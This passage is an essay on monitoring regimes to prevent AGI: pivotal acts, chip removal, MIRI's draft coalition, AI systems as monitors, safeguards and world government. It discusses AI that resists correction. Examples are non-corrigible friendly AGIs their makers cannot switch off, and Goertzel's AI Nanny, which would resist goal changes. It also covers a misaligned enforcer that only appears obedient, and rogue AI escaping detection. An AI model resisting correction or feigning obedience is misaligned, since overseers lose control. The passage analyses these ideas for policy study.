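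Buterin is open to some monitoring but rejects the idea, common in discussions of Bostrom's hypothesis, that a dominant power must watch everyone. He would rather strengthen defenses ("armor the sheep") than "hunt down all the wolves". He still thinks slowing down superintelligence is good and that the least intrusive way to do it is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Some secure hardware technology would also help verify such a treaty. His main worry is that military projects would demand exemptions.

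His approach is also hard to combine with a pivotal act. It needs several parties with AI nearly as good as the leader's, and a group that had just destroyed its rivals' chips would have left no such parties. He thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of all the others. A defensive world would need few inspectors of AI projects, but many sensors that test the air and people for disease. Collecting this health data would also intrude on people, though less than a camera around the neck.

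### Containing weaker AI with stronger AI

Some people who dislike the idea of a pivotal act expect governments and large companies to stay well ahead of everyone else. It might then be unnecessary to stop a hobbyist from building an AGI at home, because stronger systems would expose the AGI's plans and deny it money, computers and laboratories. This would be especially plausible if an AI needs resources and human cooperation, as well as intelligence, to take over the world.

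How long the stronger side has to act depends on its lead and on how much cheaper attack is than defence. Suppose the leader has L times the resources of a new rival, and an attacker can win with 1/A of the defender's resources. If the rival doubles its resources every D months and the leader's stay constant, the leader has

T = D × log2(L / A)

months to find the rival and stop it. With a millionfold lead, monthly doubling and an attacker who needs a tenth of the defender's resources, T is about 17 months. If an attacker needs only a thousandth, T is 10 months, and if a millionth is enough, the leader has no time at all. These inputs are guesses, but they show why people who agree about the size of the lead can disagree about whether it helps.

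Steven Byrnes is pessimistic that good AGIs could reliably stop bad ones. An AI-generated abstract of his essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) gives several reasons why even powerful good AGIs would often fail. Attack may be easier than defence, the good AGIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough. Lack of trust could matter a great deal, because an AI that needs permission to enter another country's networks could lose to one that enters without it.

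According to the same abstract, better computer security, global coordination and social resilience are unlikely to solve these problems. The remaining options are to prevent all AGIs by force, to build a massive defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe, or to use friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning their makers cannot correct them or switch them off. The abstract rates the chances of carrying out such measures as low. Under the third option, the makers would no longer face the danger of a rival's AGI, but they would depend completely on the good intentions of their own.

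A lead can also shrink. Suppose the first group's AI took 10^28 FLOP to train, and outsiders can secretly use 10^24. If the group stops improving its AI while algorithms elsewhere improve threefold a year, outsiders could match it after about 8.4 years. If research elsewhere slows to a tenth of that pace, they would need about 84 years. The group could stay ahead by improving its own system, but each new version might be misaligned, the danger that led it to impose the ban. A commenter on Critch's post about pivotal acts argued that a safe leading project could protect people without shutting down the others, but noted that less cautious projects could overtake it because being careful takes time and money.

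Containment would leave home computers alone until somebody used them to cause trouble. But the leader would have to notice the trouble within T months, so its systems would need to monitor computer networks, bank transfers, DNA orders and anything else a hostile AI might use. This could require as much monitoring as a ban, though it would track what AI systems do in the world instead of who is training them.

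### Many institutions instead of one

Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) objects mainly to a single laboratory acting alone. It predicts that if an AGI company planned to shut down its competitors by force, other institutions would refuse to cooperate with it, its employees would come to suspect one another of disloyalty, and the company would feel pressure to use a powerful tool quickly once it had one. Rivals who heard of the plan would fear for their safety and race harder. They would probably also hide more of their hardware, which would make any later ban harder to monitor.

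He supports developing ways to destroy hardware without hurting people, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, for emergencies like an AGI loose on the internet or a country developing AGI unsafely. But he objects to AGI companies planning and building them. Instead, a company could show its early systems to influential outsiders who had doubted that such abilities were possible, and those outsiders could then support regulation.

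Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) describes a possible "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One group could impose this system on the world, or several states and companies could each build part of it, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory. Critch thinks gradual change by many parties would be safer because it would not alter the whole world at once. He admits that it would involve many coordination problems and that the example needs more detail.

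In response, Yudkowsky asked how the people running the emitters would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He added that vague plans only sound less frightening than his own example of burning all GPUs. Another commenter argued that a system able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be large and complex, so a rogue AI could probably hack it. A third suspected that the emitters would in practice be missiles with a small explosive charge, and asked what would happen if the system detected a rogue AI in Russia or China, or raised a false alarm.

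Critch's idea addresses who should act, and it has real advantages there because no single group would control all the emitters. But it does little to reduce the monitoring. Even if each country watched only its own computers, together they would have to watch all of them, and everyone's safety would depend on the least careful country. Some supporters of unilateral action also doubt that so many parties would agree. One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* guessed that aiming to act alone makes success several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for the hostility it provokes. The guess isn't based on a calculation, but nobody has shown it to be wrong.

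### Removing the chips and the factories

The remaining alternative is to slow any violation by decommissioning existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them. Scher and colleagues estimate that this might extend the breakout time to a decade or more.

A long breakout time makes inspection much easier. Suppose rebuilding takes ten years and other governments need two years to respond. Inspectors then have eight years to notice. If they visit likely sites once a year and each round has only a 30% chance of spotting the project, they have a 94% chance of finding it in time. Yearly visits would be useless against a country that keeps 10,000 H100s and can break out in about 28 hours. If hardly any AI chips were left, inspectors would also have less to check, because they would not need to verify what running chips were computing. They could watch for new chip plants, which take years to build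 and need rare machines from a handful of suppliers.

Three problems limit this advantage. The ten years start only when the existing chips are gone, so the regime would first need the same worldwide search for hidden clusters as MIRI's main plan. Gaming cards and ordinary computers would also survive unless the regime removed those too. Finally, algorithms could improve a lot in ten years. If the required computing fell threefold a year, a run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need under 2 × 10^21 after a decade, which one home PC could finish in two to seven months. With research at a tenth of its former pace, the requirement would fall only threefold over the decade. Losing the chips would slow research, but the regime would probably have to keep restricting it too.

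By a rough calculation, the economic cost would be very large. If the world's AI chips amounted to 10 million H100-equivalents, replacing them at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each would cost $310 billion. The loss of their use would soon exceed that. World GDP is roughly $112 trillion a year, so if existing AI contributed even 1% of it, the world would lose more than $1 trillion every year, about as much as Bostrom's Panopticon would cost to run. The most advanced chip plants also make processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, so closing them entirely would damage the whole electronics industry. Letting them make only permitted chips would require inspectors to stay in the plants.

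Scher and colleagues, who would keep the chips, call their plan a compromise between effectiveness and political feasibility. They are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce it would be enough. After a pivotal act, the first group could destroy the plants without anyone's agreement, but the people harmed would not have accepted the reason for it, and some of them would start rebuilding.

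### Which alternative leaves the least monitoring?

The table ranks the alternatives from least monitoring to most, assuming that each works as its supporters hope.

| Alternative | What someone still has to watch | How closely | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Germs and network attacks, and large chip clusters if there is a hardware treaty, as Buterin wants | Constantly, but mostly not people | One attack that nobody can stop |
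| No chips or factories | Chip plants, equipment suppliers, hidden chips, some research | Yearly visits after a thorough first search | Algorithms that need few chips |
| Deterrence | Large projects of rival states, and AI chips | Constantly, by spies and inspectors | Small or well-hidden projects |
| Stronger AI as guard | Whatever AI systems do on networks, in markets and in laboratories | Constantly | A shrinking lead |
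| Critch's AI immune system | Every computer that could run a rogue AI | Constantly, by each country | The least careful country |

Removing the chips and factories is the better-supported way to reduce monitoring, because the estimate of a decade depends on how long industry takes to build things, which people know something about. Defence would be the better option only if it worked, and its supporters cannot test that in advance against an AI that does not exist yet. The two could also be done in sequence, since a world without AI chips would have some years to install air filters, secure its software and stockpile vaccines, but without the advanced AI that Buterin expects to speed up the work.

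The ranking would change if a home computer were enough to build AGI. Destroying data centers would no longer stop anyone, and governments could not deter builders they couldn't identify. The remaining options would be defences that withstand rival AGIs, a guardian AI that stays far ahead of them, and surveillance of everyone.

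## Who would run the monitoring, and what would limit their power?

Writers have suggested that the monitoring be run by a coalition of states, by one or more AI systems, or by the group that carried out the pivotal act. An inspectorate that can enter any data center, question any researcher and switch off other people's computers could also use those powers against political opponents or commercial competitors.

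### A coalition of states

In MIRI's draft for a negotiated halt, an Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate described earlier. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and either can veto any decision. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the Council can recall him or her. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that owners must register, or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

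Neither the United States nor China has to trust the technical body, because each checks compliance with its own intelligence services and the body must give both countries everything it receives, unfiltered. An official who hid evidence of a secret Chinese data center would still have to fool the American agencies. But this also sends inspection data from every member country to both countries' intelligence services, which could use it for purposes unrelated to AI.

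The other members have much less influence. They can attend review conferences and recommend amendments, but the Council may ignore their recommendations and can amend the agreement without them. Any country may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its registered clusters and chipmaking equipment. Members could still attack it later if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build ASI.

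When a member uses force as a last resort, the Council reviews the action only afterwards. The attacker must publish its reasons and may not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. But the Council works by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues leave open which other countries might join the Council. Under the consensus rule, each new member would add a check on abuse but could also block action.

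The technical body could also require chips that the Council can disable remotely. Both Council members must agree to use this power, but together they could cut off any country's AI, and the draft gives that country no court in which to challenge them.

### AI systems as monitors

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that an AI do the monitoring instead in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* The "singularity" is a point at which self-improving AI changes the world faster than people can follow. The "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a large force of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and would strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. It would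 avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) suggests that a coalition of loosely cooperating AGIs, and the people who direct them, could use universal surveillance to keep others from building more. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, partly because people who run AGI projects like power. A very good encrypted system might protect privacy, but he does not know whether one is possible. He thinks humanity could survive with a handful of these AGIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely, because he knows of no way to keep them cooperating.

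AI would make surveillance much cheaper. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for some 16 million people, or one for every 180. At the same ratio, watching the whole world would take about 45 million employees, as well as informers. An AI system could do most of that work for the price of the computing, and its operators could watch more people without recruiting or training anyone.

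Human staff can also refuse orders or act without them. On the night the Berlin Wall opened, Stasi officer Harald Jäger was in charge of passport control at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing. Thousands of people were pressing at the gate and his superiors gave him no clear instructions, so he let them through. Bostrom imagines a centralized AI police force that could reliably suppress any resistance. He worries that leaders might then kill much of their own population if robots could replace the workers. But he adds that such a ruler would often have less reason to kill, because the police would already keep him in power and automation would make it cheap to feed everyone. A ruler who spared his people could still deny them any political freedom.

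If an AI did the monitoring, fewer people would be in a position to refuse abusive orders, so the risk of abuse would depend mainly on whom the AI obeyed. An AI that followed one person's orders would make that person a dictator. One that acted on its own values couldn't be bribed or threatened, but people couldn't correct it either. A commenter on Herd's post objected to such an AI because the choice seemed irreversible, and its makers might give it the wrong values or fail to foresee the side effects of its actions. The commenter was more hopeful about an AI that took instructions from people, for example through a United Nations commission. The commission would then need protection from capture.

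An AI enforcer would also have to be the kind of system that the ban's supporters say nobody can yet align. MIRI's draft is meant to stop development before such a system exists, so its inspectors would be people using ordinary software. AI enforcers could therefore exist only after a pivotal act, or after a halt that came too late to prevent such a system. If the enforcer only appeared obedient, its makers would have given a misaligned AI access to the world's surveillance systems and perhaps a force of robots, which is close to the disaster the ban is supposed to prevent.

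### The group that carried out the pivotal act

The group that carried out the act would control the monitoring from the first day, because no other institution would exist yet to share it. Herd expects AI to improve too gradually for the first group to melt GPUs with nanomachines, so he thinks the group would have to break into rival projects' software to sabotage them, then monitor everyone closely to prevent new ones. He warns that the attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war. If it succeeded, one company's staff or one government's officials would run surveillance in countries they had just attacked.

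Herd also fears that the worst actor would move first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction. Suppose five groups could act. Four are cautious, and each has a 2% chance of acting in any month. The fifth is reckless and has a 20% chance. The reckless group would go first about 70% of the time.

The group's employees could restrain it only while it still needed them. Its home government might take over, and Herd thinks a government would be more likely than a company to attempt the act. Bostrom points out that his argument for stronger global governance doesn't require it to be legitimate. Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would be enough if one superpower could impose a solution on everyone in an emergency.

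Herd hopes that the first people to control an AGI would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits to win over other governments, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. They would then use their AGI to work out how to give an AI good values, and release such an AI to act independently before somebody ruthless took power. On this plan, the group would eventually give up control, but only its own intentions would ensure that it did.

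### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom uses the term "turnkey totalitarianism" for a surveillance system that a well-meaning government builds and a worse one could switch on. He quotes a writer named Sanchez, who imagines a law that puts cameras in every home for the police to activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years. But the cameras would be hard to remove, and would be too powerful a tool if they were controlled by people acting from panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

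The risk is greater when one institution governs the whole world. Bostrom calls a world government a single point of failure because a harmful ideology or interest group could capture it and might then never allow experiments that could reveal a better way. People under a bad national government can at least compare it with others, and some can leave.

He also offers the counterargument that a careful surveillance project started in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one from starting in a crisis. That holds only if the careful project keeps its safeguards when the crisis comes.

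MIRI's draft would put cameras in data centers, not homes, but it would still create tools that a later government could misuse, including a register of the world's important chips, a list of the people able to build advanced AI, and perhaps a remote switch to disable the chips. The switch would become more powerful as the economy came to depend more on AI.

### Institutions that last for millions of years

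Tyrannies usually end because the ruler dies, a successor changes course, officials stop believing in the system, or a foreign army defeats it. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove these limits. According to the paper, AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly far into the future, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

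Digital copying is much of the reason such an institution could last for a very long time. Suppose it stores its goals in several places, each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption per year, and machines restore every copy each year to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that most become corrupt in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2.3 billion. AI systems built to serve those goals would not age, and could replace one another without changing their loyalties. If no outside power were strong enough to defeat the institution, little else could end it.

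The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it fails if all the copies share the same flaw. It also assumes that an AI's values are a separate file that engineers can back up. Humans seem to hold their values in habits, intuitions and patterns of thought that change with experience, and AGI might do the same. In that case, its operators could restore the whole system from an old copy whenever its values drifted, but it would lose what it had learned since, which might include knowledge of new ways to hide a forbidden project.

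An institution of this kind is the best candidate for pushing a permanent ban's yearly risk of failure ever closer to zero. It could keep the world safe from AGI, but it could just as reliably preserve its founders' mistakes and prejudices. There may also be little time to decide what it should preserve. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that explosive technological progress would bring, in quick succession, many new ways of making things last.

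### Would the safeguards work?

One safeguard is to require several parties to consent to each search. In the table, each party is assumed to approve 90% of justified requests and 20% of abusive ones, independently of the others.

| Who must agree | Justified searches that go ahead | Abusive searches that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 6% |
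| All five | 59% | 0.03% |

MIRI's draft requires both the United States and China to approve a challenge inspection. Requiring approval from any three of five parties would block abusive inspections almost as well and let nearly all justified ones go ahead. However, allies tend to vote together, so more abusive inspections would get through in practice. The United States and China would also have to give up their vetoes, and might prefer no agreement to that. The rule would not cover searches outside the procedure, such as the two countries' own espionage.

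Bostrom suggests building a consent requirement into the technology, which he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 shows how the system could require permission from any three of five parties. The key that unlocks the recordings is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each party knows one other point on the curve. Any three parties can calculate the key because three points determine a parabola. Two parties working together learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both their points.

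This protects recordings until the parties agree to open them, but a system that looks for forbidden projects in real time has to analyse the data before then. Whoever controls the analysing software could therefore see the data without the other parties' consent.

Automated checks that report only violations reduce the number of people who see private material, but the software needs a definition of a violation. An operator could add a new offence in an update, and the people under surveillance might never notice. It would be better to require the parties to jointly approve every change and to let each party test the program on its own examples.

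Bostrom also mentions a human check that would be harder for officials to control. When the AI flagged a recording, the system would hide the person's identity and send the recording to 100 random citizens. It would go to the authorities only if at least ten of the citizens voted to investigate. If each citizen had a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, the panel would send the authorities recordings of about 3% of the innocent people flagged. But if a tenth of the population would vote against anyone who looked or spoke a certain way, that figure would rise to about 55% for flagged people in that group. To prevent this, the system would need to hide much more than names and faces, or require more votes.

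Narrow mandates would limit what inspectors could look for. Bostrom says the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. AI research is not yet such an act, and many people do it for a living. MIRI's draft names the kinds of research it would restrict, but the technical body can change the list. The draft treats unauthorised development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build ASI, whatever its real purpose. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and should clearly exclude harmless systems such as spellcheckers. The rules need some flexibility because a fixed list of methods would soon become outdated, but an inspectorate could use that flexibility to expand its powers.

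Outside approval, a limited mandate and expiry dates all failed in one American case. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the government demand business records relevant to terrorism investigations, with the approval of a secret court. In 2006 the court agreed that "relevant" could cover the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. The law had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it several times while the public did not know how the court had interpreted it. From 1979 to 2012 the same court turned down only 11 of about 34,000 surveillance applications, though it made the government change others before approving them. After Edward Snowden revealed the phone programme in 2013, an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it, and Congress ended it in 2015. Scher and colleagues mention existing American surveillance as a precedent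 for their proposals, but the phone programme is a warning that safeguards depend on the public knowing how officials use their powers.

MIRI's draft agreement has review conferences every three years but no expiry date. The reviews can't end the ban, because either Council member can block any change. An expiry date would force governments to defend the monitoring regularly, but it would defeat the purpose of a permanent ban. If the agreement needed renewing every three years, with a 95% chance of success each time, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting 30 years. A compromise would be to keep the ban permanent but let particular powers, such as access to private files, expire unless governments renewed them.

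Bostrom lists other ways safeguards can fail. People might subvert a well-intentioned project while building it, or discover its flaws only after it has operated normally for some time. Even a system that worked as intended could inspire other governments to build versions without the democratic controls. A ban on AGI might encourage this by funding the development of surveillance tools that any government could then copy or buy.

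### Is a race more dangerous?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a regime that centralizes AI infrastructure and tracks researchers, but they argue that continuing the race carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. They expect that a private company, perhaps working with a government, would probably build the first ASI with little public oversight. If the company managed to align it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would give governments time to set up better institutions first.

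*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) independently supports the claim about the race. It examines what Carvalho calls a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He also thinks AI could create great abundance and unprecedented freedom.

The reply compares the danger of the race with the danger of the monitors, who could still be dangerous even if the race is worse. The race may settle who holds power within a few years, while the risk that someone captures a monitoring regime grows for as long as the regime lasts. Suppose the race has a 20% chance of ending in a permanent dictatorship, and a monitoring regime has a 0.5% chance of doing so each year. The regime's total risk would match the race's after about 45 years and reach about 39% after a century. Nobody knows the true rates,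 but the argument is stronger for a halt of a few decades than for a permanent ban.

A dictatorship that captured MIRI's coalition might also be easier to overthrow than one with an ASI. The draft keeps AI near its present level, so a captured inspectorate would still need human officials, and some of them could refuse. This is a reason to prefer a negotiated halt to a pivotal act, which would give the monitors a far stronger AI. Scher and colleagues warn that the race could leave a few people in control of an unrivalled AI, and a pivotal act would put the group that carried it out in the same position.

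Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards against abuse by national governments. When they released the draft in late 2025, they said they planned a post on the authoritarianism that the agreement itself might enable.

### The position in October 2026

None of the measures that governments and companies announced in the autumn of 2026 gives an international body the right to inspect AI chips or laboratories. On September 25, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The next exchange is due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement the next day referred to the talks as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune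 reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that nobody can enforce in court. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026).

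Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies, according to a September 2026 report by the news agency ANI on the reaction to Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These evaluators would resemble the resident auditors in Scher's list of verification methods, except that the companies invite them and could ask them to leave. Some public authorities have legal powers over AI companies. The European Commission, for example, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models under the European Union's AI Act. But those powers cover models on the European market and do not include searching the world for hidden chips.

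Scher and colleagues describe one possible path from the present to their agreement. It starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and some sharing of information. Secure channels between officials follow, along with yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking each other's chips. Inspectors would receive a mandate only when the full agreement took effect. The channel and series of talks announced in September belong to the early part of that path.

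## Would such a regime be a world government in practice?

The talks that the United States and China announced in September 2026 give nobody authority over anyone. Under a full regime, inspectors could enter buildings in almost any country, and somebody would need the power to overrule a government that turned them away. Whether that makes the regime a world government matters because the objections philosophers have raised to world government for centuries would then apply to it, and because many governments that might sign an arms-control treaty would refuse to join anything they recognised as a world government.

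Whether such a regime would be a world government in practice depends on who can do what to whom once it is running, not on how it started. The Allies occupied West Germany and supervised the writing of its 1949 constitution, and the result was a federal democracy. In 1933 the German parliament itself voted to give Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws.

### States, world governments and singletons

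The most widely used definition of a state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he described it as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. Other people may use force only as far as the state allows, as when the law lets a shop's guards hold a thief. Weber also argued that a state can be defined only by the means it uses, not by its aims.

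The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines the term as the idea of all humankind united under one common political authority. Philosophers disagree about how much power such an authority must have. John Rawls meant a single regime with the legal powers that central governments normally exercise. He rejected the idea because he expected it to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire whose regions kept fighting for their freedom. Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, required more than Rawls did. His minimum is compulsory third-party settlement of disputes under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature that can enforce its decisions, and some form of central leadership. The philosopher Thomas Pogge rejects the all-or-nothing choice and would give central institutions the final say on some matters and states on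 others.

Many scholars prefer the term "global governance". The political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter uses it for collective regulation without coercion, for example through networks of officials from different countries. Bostrom uses it for institutions that could compel states to cooperate, so what he calls strong global governance would be closer to world government in Slaughter's terms. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, describes a similar division among scholars, with some envisioning a formal world state and others a much looser system.

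In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the international relations scholar Alexander Wendt builds on Weber's definition. He argues that a world state would require states to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat a threat to one as a threat to all, and accept a procedure for making binding and legitimate decisions about using their combined force. They could keep their own cultures, economies, local politics and even armies, and the world state would not need a single leader. Wendt thinks a completed European Union would qualify if it covered the whole world.

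Wendt expects a world state to form whether or not anyone bans AGI. As evidence he cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has about 200 today. If he is right, a strong global regime to prevent AGI would bring forward a world state that was coming anyway. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little except death is beyond human choice. The number of states also rose during the 20th century as colonies became independent, which weakens the trend as evidence.

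*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world government, either a democratic republic or a dictatorship, but it could also be a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that enough people followed and enforced on everyone else.

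He suggests that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life. It could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and leave people to run everything else. Of the possibilities in his essay, this "subtle enforcer" is the closest to an AI that only prevents rival AGI. Few people would call it a government, even though states would be unable to defy it.

### Bostrom's argument for strong global governance

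Bostrom's case for global governance starts from the fact that a government with perfect surveillance and control of its own citizens can still build the dangerous technology itself. Bostrom thinks effective global governance would make the solution trivial, even if every nuclear power had a strong incentive to strike first. A global institution could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons, then inspect those states as intrusively as necessary to make sure that nobody rebuilt one. Or it could keep its own arsenal as a buffer against anyone who tried.

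The same two options exist for AGI. A regime could ban it everywhere and inspect everyone, or it could keep a powerful AI of its own, which would require less monitoring but concentrate more force in one place.

Global governance also has to deal with states that will not police their own citizens. Bostrom imagines a biological discovery that lets one malicious person start a pandemic that kills billions. A single country without continuous surveillance would then endanger all the others. It might refuse surveillance because it valued personal freedom or because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom compares such a country, however well governed otherwise, to a "failed state" whose lack of internal control makes it a haven for pirates and terrorists.

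Under this comparison, other countries may treat a constitutional protection as a defect and complain about it. The United States could face such complaints, since its courts might strike down parts of an AI research ban on free-speech grounds. If home computers became powerful enough to train AGI, so could any country whose courts protected the privacy of the home.

In Bostrom's argument, global governance would only have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the most dangerous technologies and manage the worst cases in which states damage a shared resource. He thinks a single dominant superpower could suffice. It would not need to govern other countries from day to day, but it would have to be able to defeat them.

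Bostrom doubts that states would build this capacity in time through ordinary diplomacy. During the Cold War everyone accepted that a nuclear war could happen by accident, and scrapping most of the weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. One government can hold up an agreement for years, and by the time it agrees, another may have changed its mind.

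In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson questions the competence of existing institutions as well as their power. He worries that they handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites policymakers' response to extreme fears about nanotechnology. He would prioritize improving governance, so that people could gain its benefits with fewer drawbacks. Better governance would help any of the regimes considered here, but it would not settle how much power they should have.

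### Six tests

Six tests follow from these definitions.

- **Compulsory membership.** A state claims authority over everyone in its territory, while a treaty binds only the countries that join.
- **Direct reach to individuals.** Before 1789 the American Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax their citizens. Alexander Hamilton thought this was the arrangement's basic flaw, and the new constitution let the federal government act on individuals.
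- **Its own force.** Weber contrasts rulers who depend on aristocrats with their own means of war and administration with rulers who control the staff and equipment themselves. He thought the modern state had developed by taking these means away from everyone else.
- **A veto or a right to leave.** The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that people whom a world government harmed could not "vote with their feet" against it. States that cannot leave are in a similar position.
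- **Breadth of subjects.** Rawls's definition requires the normal powers of a central government, which cover far more than one technology.
- **Who can change the rules.** German lawyers use the word *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* for an institution's power to decide the extent of its own powers.

Two existing institutions show how much weight each test should carry. European Union law binds citizens directly and covers subjects from fishing to data protection. But the Union has no army, Britain left it in 2020, and it can change its founding treaties only if every member agrees. The UN Security Council can issue orders that bind every UN member and can authorise war, and the UN Charter has no clause on leaving. In 2001 the Council ordered all countries to pass laws against financing terrorism, and in 2004 it ordered them to pass laws to keep private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction.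 But UN members never supplied the troops that the Charter called for, and any one of five countries can veto the Council's decisions.

Hardly anyone calls either institution a government, although both pass some of the tests. In both, the members keep most of the force, and at least some of them can block an unwelcome expansion of power. Who controls the force and who can block an expansion are therefore better guides to whether a body is a government than breadth or direct reach. A body that had its own force, and that no outsider could block or limit, would be a government over whatever subject it chose.

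The table applies the tests to four designs. The last column is partly guesswork, because Bostrom describes the surveillance system in much more detail than the institution that would make every country adopt it.

| Test | IAEA-type agency | MIRI's US–China coalition | Single enforcer after a pivotal act | High-tech Panopticon under global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | No | Joining is voluntary, but the ban also covers outsiders | Yes | Yes |
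| Direct reach to individuals | No, it deals with governments and plant operators | Partly, through interviews with researchers, but national authorities punish offenders | Yes | Yes, everyone, probably through national police |
| Its own force | None | None, but members supply theirs | Yes, the strongest in the world | Enough to compel any state |
| Veto or right to leave | Countries can leave | Vetoes for the United States and China; others can leave but must give up their chips | Neither | Neither |
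| Breadth of subjects | Nuclear material | AI training, chips and some research | Rival AGI at first, then whatever the enforcer decides | The gravest dangers, but with recordings of everything |
| Who can change the rules | The member countries | The United States and China | The enforcer | The global institution |
| World government? | No | On AI only, and only for the other members and outsiders | Yes, in power if not in legitimacy | Yes |

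The coalition differs from the IAEA most sharply in how it treats outsiders. India and Pakistan, which built their bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, eventually resumed normal relations with most of the world. In the MIRI draft, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to ASI without supervision, and every member must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent ASI in non-member countries. Scher and colleagues make this commitment stronger than the nuclear one because they think nobody can be allowed to build ASI even once.

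A country such as Peru would therefore have little choice. It could join and accept limits set by the American and Chinese governments. If it stayed out, it would lose access to advanced chips and still face sanctions or force if it tried to build ASI. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join, partly because of American and Chinese influence.

The coalition would still lack the separate staff and weapons of a modern state, because its inspectorate would depend on its members' spies, police and armies. Weber used the term "estates" for political associations of this kind, in which a lord has to share power with an aristocracy that controls its own means of rule. If the coalition governed the world's AI, the American and Chinese governments would do the governing through their shared inspectorate.

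### The case that control of one vital matter is sovereignty

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of sovereignty as supreme legal and coercive authority over a population and territory. On that account, whoever can search any building on Earth for forbidden AI, and overrule any government that objects, is sovereign over AGI development, on which everyone's survival depends if the ban's supporters are right. A government that could not keep foreign inspectors out of its military data centers would no longer have the final say over its own defence. Limiting the regime to one subject would not stop it from being a state, because Max Weber defines a state by its means rather than its aims.

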